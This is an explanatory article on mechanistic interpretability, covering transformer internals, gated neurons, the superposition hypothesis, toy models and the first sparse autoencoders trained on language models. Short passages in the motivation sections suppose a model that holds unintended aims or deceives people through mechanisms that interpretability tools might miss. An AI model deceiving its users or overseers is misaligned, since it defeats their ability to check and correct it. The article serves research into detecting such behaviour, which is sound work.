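# Sparse autoencoders and the search for interpretable units in large language models

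## Neurons, activations and what an interpretable unit would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by studying the network's internals as well as its behaviour. Its main subject today is the large language model, a network that predicts text. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a model, and the engineers who run the training do not know beforehand what computations those numbers will produce. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) described the programme as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, with finding the right components as the first step. Much of the debate in the field since then has been about that step. One candidate is the neuron, which is already part of the network. Another is the "feature" of a sparse autoencoder, a small second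 network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation in terms of the residual stream, which holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it.

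Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". The model first looks up a stored vector for that token, its embedding, and this becomes the starting state of the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block computes how much weight to give to each token up to and including the current one, and adds a weighted mix of information from their residual streams. This is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on the current position alone and adds its own result. If x is the residual stream at the start of a layer, then

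x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

Every block adds to the same vector, so the final scores are a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher can therefore work out how much any block, or part of a block, added directly to the score of "Paris". Indirect effects, where one block changes what a later block does, are much harder to measure.

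The usual measure of how well a model predicts is its loss. For one token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 percent, 0.7 if it was 50 percent, and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Training lowers the average loss over a huge body of text. Interpretability researchers also use loss to measure how much a change inside the model harms its predictions, by checking how far the loss rises.

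### What a neuron does

The word "activation" has two related uses. It can mean the whole vector that a model holds at one layer for one token, or the single number that one unit outputs there. A neuron, in a transformer, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It outputs a single number, and the model multiplies that number by a fixed vector belonging to the neuron and adds the product to the residual stream. As Ferrando and colleagues write it out, the whole output of an MLP block is just the sum of these products:

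MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n₁ is the activation of neuron 1 on this token and w₁ is its output vector. The activations change from token to token, while the output vectors stay the same after training. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 12,288 neurons in each of its 36 layers, or 442,368 in all.

In older designs a neuron compared the residual stream with one stored input vector and passed the result through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a neuron was either off or on to some degree. Most current models use gated neurons instead, commonly of a type called SwiGLU. Noam Shazeer introduced it in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted it. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

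activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite ways. Swish(z) is z/(1 + e^−z). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and in between it dips to about −0.28.

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron does anything, and the other input determines the sign of its activation. If the gate value is 3 and the other value is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the sign has no meaning by itself, since flipping the signs of both w_in and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. For example, Shone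 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" through its negative activations, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

The standard way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the model on a lot of text and read the passages where the neuron's activation is strongest. This is easy to get wrong with gated neurons. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of its two inputs. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that closely matches the token "again". On 67.7 percent of tokens, its gate value was positive and its other value negative, so it suppressed "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next token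 was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". They saw no pattern where both values were positive, but a clear one where both were negative, which happened on 17.3 percent of tokens. The product of two negatives is positive, so here the neuron promoted "again", most strongly on tokens like "once", where "again" was often the right continuation. Earlier tools listed only a neuron's largest positive activations, which would have missed this pattern.

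### Directions that no neuron matches

Neurons are a natural place to look for meaning because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The numbers that make up the residual stream have no such standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get essentially the same model with different numbers in every slot. Even so, nothing forces a model to give each concept its own neuron. A concept may instead correspond to a direction, that is, to a particular combination of many numbers. An invented example with two neurons, A and B, shows how:

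| Text | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French contract | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| French poem | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| English contract | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| English poem | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Neuron A is most active on French contracts and half as active on French poems and English contracts, which share neither language nor genre. Neuron B is also hard to interpret on its own. Together, however, the two neurons fully encode both properties, since their sum gives the language and their difference gives the genre. Language therefore lies along the direction (1, 1) and genre along (1, −1), and neither direction lines up with a single neuron. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how strongly that direction is present in the activation.

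This example has as many concepts as neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, real models store more concepts than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap slightly.

Researchers often use three techniques to work with directions and neurons. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on activations from labelled examples. Given the four texts above with their languages marked, a linear probe could learn the rule "French if A + B is more than 4". A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. Researchers have to choose the concept and collect the labels before they can train a probe, and the probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations.

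Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or by turning a unit up or down. Adding 2 to both A and B would turn the state for an English contract into the state for a French one, and if later layers rely on that state, the model should carry on in French. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when a large multiple of one neuron's output vector was added to the residual stream or subtracted from it, for every neuron in the model. With the vector of one layer 7 neuron added, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. In about 4 percent of all the replies, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

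Ablation means switching a unit off, or replacing its value, to see what depends on it. The choice of replacement matters. If a researcher sets neuron A to zero while the model reads a French contract, the pair (4, 2) becomes (0, 2), the state for an English poem. This gives the model false information rather than just removing information. Replacing A with its average over the four texts gives (2, 2), which does not favour either language or either genre. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this "mean ablation" for their main tests in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They note that zeroing is simpler but can put a model into states it would not normally reach.

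Researchers can also ablate many units at once and measure the damage by the change in loss. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the MLP blocks that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that rise would mean that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent.

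### Four tests of a unit

Researchers can mean different things when they call a unit "interpretable" or "meaningful", and a good deal of disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish four meanings in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

One criterion for judging a method is recoverability, or whether it finds structure that is really in the model. Researchers can check this directly only on artificial data, where they know the structure because they built it. Real language models have no agreed list of concepts to compare the results with, so the evidence is always indirect.

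A unit is semantically interpretable if a short description of what it responds to, written by a person or another AI system, predicts its behaviour on new text. A description that fits a few hand-picked passages is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the description also holds up on near misses, meaning texts that resemble the right ones but should leave the unit inactive. A one-line description of the "again" neuron would do badly, since "active where 'again' is likely" fits its strongest double-negative cases and very little else.

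A unit is mechanistically faithful if the model uses it in its computation when nobody intervenes. Behavioural utility requires only that the unit help with some task, such as detecting harmful text or making a model answer in a chosen language. Utility depends heavily on the task. A feature that encodes the language of a text is useful for controlling the output language but hinders a search engine that should match documents across languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a system that improves retrieval by removing such features.

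Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another. For example, a probe can accurately detect a concept using information that later layers ignore. A feature can also be useful despite having a misleading label. One that seems to represent reasoning may help steer a model into a reasoning strategy, even though it responds to a stock phrase.

Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a worked example, based on an argument that Makelov and colleagues made in 2024. Suppose that a model's activation has three numbers, and that its output is the sum of the second and third. On input P the activation is (2, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On input Q the activation is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. The third number causes the difference, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is zero both times. An experimenter who does not know this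 suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0) is responsible. She runs the model on Q, but copies in the part of P's activation that lies along that direction. The activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output becomes 1, as it was for P.

The edit opened a route that the model does not use by itself, so the result does not prove that the model uses her direction, even though it appears to. Her direction took its signal from a number that the model ignores and passed it through one that is normally idle, while the third number never changed. To catch the mistake, she would have to test the two parts of her direction separately.

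Ablation can also make a unit that the model uses look irrelevant. If the model computes the same thing in two places, removing only one of them may not change its output.

### Why anyone wants such units

The main reason to look for interpretable units is to check what a model is doing without relying on its explanations. Those explanations are output from the same network and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Arora and colleagues hope that tracing circuits, the small sets of connected units behind a particular behaviour, will reveal reasoning steps that don't appear in a model's output. In one of their tests, the model is given a city and has to name the capital of the state that contains it. The model can answer without naming the state, but they found small groups of neurons that represent the step from the city to its state, and they could change the answer by steering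 those neurons.

The larger ambition goes back at least to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which the LessWrong writer testingthewaters quotes at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026). The paper compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Elhage and colleagues hoped to explain existing safety problems this way, and perhaps to anticipate those of models not yet built. The same approach might show whether a model has picked up aims that its developers did not intend and that do not appear in its written answers. This use depends above all on faithfulness, because a unit that only correlates with deception in a set of test cases could stay inactive when the model deceives someone through a different internal mechanism.

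## 2020 to 2022: why single neurons seemed unreadable

Mechanistic interpretability started with images rather than text. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that the field's original project was to reverse engineer InceptionV1, a 2014 model that sorts photographs into categories. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described the plan as understanding all the neurons, then the weights that connect them. The neurons must come first because nobody can interpret the weight between two neurons without knowing what each one responds to.

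*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that many single neurons could be interpreted. One family of neurons in an early layer responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. When the researchers generated images to activate these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and their version behaved much like the trained one. They acknowledged that some other, rare stimulus might also activate these neurons.

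Other neurons responded to several unrelated things. A neuron in a later layer, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images generated for this neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, so it was not detecting a subtle property that they share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons were a serious problem for the second step of the plan. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot examine separately.

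One circuit suggested how such neurons might arise. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found no pure car neuron in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron fed into several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The model had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing did not look like a failure to tell cars from dogs. They proposed that the mixing saved neurons, and that later layers could still work out which was present because dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place. They called this superposition. It was the only such circuit they showed, and in late 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it, because nothing later in the model uses the combination.

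### The superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have dimensions, would explain polysemantic neurons in general. It assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. It also assumes that features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs. For instance, most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head.

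A high-dimensional space can fit the extra features because their directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension. Two random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016. Measuring one feature with a dot product therefore also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference. With ten other features active at full strength, the interference is typically about 0.05, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 4,000 active, it is about as large as the signal, so the extra directions are of little use unless features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

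The hypothesis also needs a definition of a feature, and this part was weaker. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" was too broad, since it would count a blend of cat and car as a feature. "Any property that people understand" would exclude properties that a model had discovered but people had not. They provisionally defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

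### A network small enough to understand

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would produce superposition at all. They used artificial data, so that they knew the true features. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

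h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature in the compressed space. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, which gives a first estimate of each feature. The bias b shifts the estimates up or down before they pass through ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, where each feature's error counts in proportion to an assigned importance I:

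loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the m most important features and drops the others. Adding the ReLU makes the outcome depend on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

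The pentagon can be worked through by hand. Put five directions of length 1 in a plane, 72° apart. Each has a dot product of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. Suppose feature 1 is active with value 1 and the rest are zero. The five dot products are then 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.31 pushes the neighbours just below zero, and ReLU removes everything negative. Only feature 1 is left, at 0.69. The trained networks make up for the lost strength by using longer directions. Here are the readouts for one active feature and for two kinds of pair, with every active feature at 1:

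| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout works when two neighbouring features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, it misses both and reports feature 2, which is inactive. A better decoder could not fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along feature 2. The compressed state is therefore the same as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.618. Half of the ten possible pairs fail in this way.

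Whether that matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, then 90 percent of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. If each is active half the time, that share falls to 16 percent, and a network that used the pentagon would often be wrong.

### From dropping features to sharing dimensions

Elhage and colleagues described training as a balance between representing features, which lowers the loss, and interference between them, which raises it. In a network without ReLU, any overlap between two feature directions, positive or negative, raises the loss. With ReLU, a negative overlap doesn't raise the loss as long as only one feature is active, and a negative bias can cancel the effect of a small positive overlap.

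The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p. If the network stores one feature and always guesses the average for the other, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. At p = 0.05 these losses are about 0.016 and 0.0008, so storing both reduces the loss about twentyfold. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, where the better of the two arrangements switches abruptly, and above that it is better to store only one feature. Elhage and colleagues saw similar sharp boundaries in trained networks when they varied sparsity and relative importance, and called them a phase change.

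Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced parts of this work before publication. The Redwood replication found that changing the activation function moves the boundaries a good deal. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. In that paper's toy model, many features get either a whole dimension or nothing, and features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each.

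With many features of equal importance, the arrangements turned out to be strangely regular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. The scores clustered at a few fractions, each matching a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted. The researchers suspected that this was partly a quirk of their setup. Their finding about correlations seems more relevant to real models. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together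 tended to end up at right angles, where they do not interfere. This is at least consistent with a network that uses the same neurons for cars and dogs.

The compressed space in the networks described so far, like the residual stream, had no true neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer and had the network compute the absolute value of each feature. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this normally takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features separately. These networks had 40 neurons for 100 features. When features were always active, each neuron handled one feature. When each feature was active 1 percent of the time, many neurons still handled only one, but a few handled many. At 0.1 percent, every neuron handled many. A network can therefore compute with overlapping features as well as store them, at least for this function.

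### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* objects to treating the two as the same thing, as people often do. The earlier example of French and English texts had mixed neurons without superposition, because its two concepts lay at an angle to its two neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, accordingly define superposition without mentioning neurons. Under their definition, the features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

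Combining quantities in a single neuron can also be useful for computation. For example, a convenient way for a network to multiply two numbers, x and y, is to use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires neurons that respond to the sum and to the difference. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find that these neurons respond to both, and may call them polysemantic. But there are only two quantities, and the calculation requires neurons that combine them.

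Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates another case, composition, from superposition using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The example has four shapes in four colours, which makes 16 objects. One code gives each object its own neuron and needs 16. A compositional code has four neurons for shapes and four for colours, and a green square activates one of each. It has no "green square" neuron, but every neuron has a clear meaning. A dense code, the most extreme form of superposition, needs only four neurons because four on/off units have 16 patterns, but each neuron is then active for eight objects that may have nothing in common. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete, because features that combine freely leave no unused patterns in which to store others. Sparse features combine only a little, so a network can use some of both.

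Training can also mix features by accident. Before training, each feature is slightly correlated with some neurons, and training strengthens the best match. If two features have the same best match, they may both end up in that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, studied this in a toy network with a penalty that pushes each feature into a single neuron. With n features and m neurons, any two features start with the same best match with probability 1/m, so there are about n²/(2m) such collisions. In half of them the features have opposite signs and can share the neuron without hurting the network's performance. This predicts about n²/(4m) mixed neurons, which roughly matches their experiments. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is 25 mixed neurons, even though the network has ten neurons for every feature. However, their training inputs contained only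 one feature at a time, and a reader objected that the effect might shrink or vanish if features occurred together. If such accidents are common in real models, adding neurons is an inefficient fix, because the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of features.

Some neurons may seem to mix meanings only because of how researchers sort the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may share a word form. For example, a neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money looks polysemantic to someone who sorts texts by meaning, but it may just be responding to the word.

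### How well the hypothesis fitted real networks

All the evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition* came from artificial data, so Elhage and colleagues could only compare their results with earlier observations of real networks. Polysemantic neurons were weak evidence for the hypothesis, because it had been proposed to explain them. The toy networks also explained a less obvious observation, that pure and mixed neurons occur in the same layer. Important features got their own neurons, while the others shared. The toy networks also reproduced a pattern seen in language models, where a neuron appears to respond to one feature when strongly active and to several when weakly active. In the toy networks, such a neuron has a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others.

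Other observations were consistent with superposition but weren't strong evidence for it. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, as one would expect if those layers deal with rarer things, such as floppy ears instead of edges. This explanation was plausible, but it didn't rest on a measurement of rarity. Neurons in the first MLP block of language models often seemed extremely mixed, and the paper suggested that this block distinguishes many rare senses of one token, such as "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But a neuron that responds to the token regardless of language would look similar. The paper listed as an open question whether any statistical test could detect superposition in a real model. Without such a test, nobody could say how much of the mixing came from superposition and how much from rotation, useful combinations or accidents.

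### Directions instead of neurons

Most researchers still concluded that neurons were the wrong unit and that they should look for the right directions instead. The idea was older than the toy models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes a 2017 article in which Olah and colleagues already doubted that neurons were "the right semantic units". The superposition hypothesis now gave a reason for this doubt, and in 2023 automated scoring of neurons in language models seemed to confirm it. In a later note for Anthropic, Olah recalled that he would once have called superposition the field's most important open problem.

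Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features. With such a list, one might be able to show that no feature for deception takes part in a given computation, which is impossible while unknown features may be hidden among overlapping ones. They saw two basic ways to get the list and thought that a mixture of the two might also work.

One approach was to train models without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations was enough to remove it, but this raised the loss and could greatly worsen a language model's performance. Language models know about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and superposition may make room for that knowledge. The paper suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token, might be able to have more neurons without a matching increase in computation, reducing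 the need for features to share them.

The other approach was to leave the model unchanged and find its directions after training. This is a known mathematical problem called sparse coding, which involves finding a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of just a few of them. The approach does not harm the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for. Elhage and colleagues expected that applying it to a large language model would require activations from millions of neurons on billions of tokens, and perhaps a thousand times as many directions as neurons.

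## 2023: the first sparse autoencoders on language models

Anthropic's interpretability team tried both approaches and gave up on training models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models that the team trained to have only one neuron active at a time. This removed superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

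Training can favour a neuron that is on in two contexts over one that is on in only one, because the mixed neuron can give better predictions. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text has four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model can predict perfectly there, but in the other contexts it can do no better than give three tokens a probability of ⅓ each. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model can give two tokens a probability of ½ each in every context, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69.

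The remaining option was to find the directions in a model after training it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had independently taken the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, published a few weeks earlier. Both groups drew on an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer.

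### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers also call sparse coding "dictionary learning", and they call the set of directions it finds a dictionary. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed sparse coding for photographs in the 1990s, as a possible account of how the visual cortex represents images. Classic methods search for the best combination of directions separately for each vector. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but settled on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a thorough search might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract. An SAE computes its features in one step, much as an MLP block does, so it should be about as good at extracting them as the model is.

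Let h be the model's activation at one layer for one token. The SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the features:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + Dz

The list z has one entry per feature, and ReLU makes every entry zero or positive. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, so Dz is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The vector b is a fixed starting point near the middle of the data, and the numbers in c act as thresholds. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise the average of

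loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared error term favours accurate reconstruction. The other term, a sparsity penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses, favours low total feature strength. Penalising the number of active features would be preferable, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

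The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. A larger one has room for rarer patterns and usually lowers the reconstruction error, but it may split one feature into several narrower ones. L0, the average number of features active on a token, is a result of training. Raising λ lowers L0 and increases the error. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ and found that the error rose smoothly as L0 fell. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break an activation into sparse parts.

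Researchers train an SAE only on a language model's activations, without labels or information about what the model later does with them. They can therefore use a feature's effect on the model's output as an independent check.

### Two exact answers and a cheaper inexact one

Suppose that activations have two numbers, that b is zero, and that the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE has to rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6). Here are three ways to do it, with totals for λ = 0.1:

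| Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 on (1, 0) and 1.6 on (0, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.8λ | 0.28 |
| 2 on (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2.0λ | 0.20 |
| 1.95 on (0.6, 0.8) | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 1.95λ | 0.1975 |

The first two rebuild the activation exactly, but using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using two, so training favours the single feature. The penalty produces sparse descriptions in this way, but it can also favour the wrong ones. If (1, 0) stood for "French" and (0, 1) for "contract", the SAE could still reduce the penalty by having a separate "French contract" feature, whether or not the language model had one. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts in one of their larger dictionaries, and considered whether the penalty had produced them. They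 thought some of these features were probably real, because a model that treats "the" in physics texts as a unit can predict the next noun more sharply than one that adds up separate predictions for "the" and for physics.

The last row of the table shows a bias known as shrinkage, in which the SAE's output is slightly weaker than the true strength. With strength a on the third direction, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 2 − λ/2, or 1.95 for λ = 0.1. When a single feature is active, shrinkage reduces its strength by λ/2 regardless of how strong it is, so weak features shrink by a larger percentage. A feature with a true strength of 0.5 comes out at 0.45, which is 10 percent too low, and one below 0.05 comes out at zero. Researchers designed several later SAEs to remove this bias.

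The encoder has to find a good answer in one step. If it took the dot product of the activation (1.2, 1.6) with each of the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. All three features would be active, and the reconstruction would be (2.4, 3.2), twice the original activation. An encoder vector of (1, −0.75) for the first feature avoids part of the problem, because it gives 1 on the activation (1, 0) and exactly 0 on (1.2, 1.6). Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic saw their trained encoders tilt away from similar features in this way, so they let the encoder and decoder weights differ. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both in their main experiments, which halves the memory. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the Anthropic work on another one-layer model, the encoder and decoder vectors of a typical feature were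 about 60° apart.

### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied what they considered the simplest language model that nobody really understood, a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 in detail. Some features stopped activating during training, so four times in each run the researchers reset these dead features to point at activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. In the end, 168 of the 4,096 features were still dead, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million.

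One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98 percent among its strongest activations and 25 percent among its weakest. The feature does not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead.

No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic as this feature does. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 texts that activated it most, and it had just one example. The neuron whose activations best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Studying the model neuron by neuron would probably never have revealed that it treats Arabic separately. In a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, another SAE found a feature whose activations had a correlation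 of 0.91 with the first feature's.

A second feature is active on DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The researchers compared it with a simple program that tests for such strings. In nearly all the disagreements they examined, the feature was right. For instance, it was active on DNA sequences with spaces, which the program rejected. They picked these examples because a program can check them, but can't check a feature such as "text about fantasy games".

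To get a fairer picture of the whole dictionary, co-author Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each unit, then scored it out of 14 based on his confidence in it, how well it fitted the activating tokens and the promoted output tokens, and how specific it was. The texts came from the whole range of activation strengths, and he scored each part of the range separately. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

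The difference is large, but it is based on one rater and 162 units, in a model with very few neurons for the variety of text it predicts. It may not hold for neurons in larger models.

The researchers also replaced the model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the MLP block normally provides, and 94.5 percent with the largest dictionary and a weak penalty. They warn that such percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because a model with no MLP output is a very poor baseline. A transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP block can reach similar figures.

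### The Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two small multi-layer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, mainly from the residual stream. They used between 5 and 50 million activations, and a run took less than an hour on a single GPU. They scored the features automatically by how well a written description predicted each feature's activations, measured as a correlation (from −1 to 1). The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to words beginning with "w", and the one that scored −0.11 had the description "actions performed by a subject or object".

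On average, SAE features scored higher than random directions, the residual stream's own dimensions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve. The features' advantage was large in early layers, but by layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA directions, and in the last layer they scored little better than any baseline. These tests didn't compare features with neurons, since the residual stream's dimensions aren't neurons. In MLP blocks, the researchers found many features that scored higher than neurons, but so many others were dead that the remaining dictionary was sometimes smaller than the set of neurons it was meant to replace.

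They also tested whether the features matter to the model's behaviour. In one task, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with Vanessa instead of Bob, recorded the feature strengths, and copied some of them into the original run:

h′ = h + Σ (z̄ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

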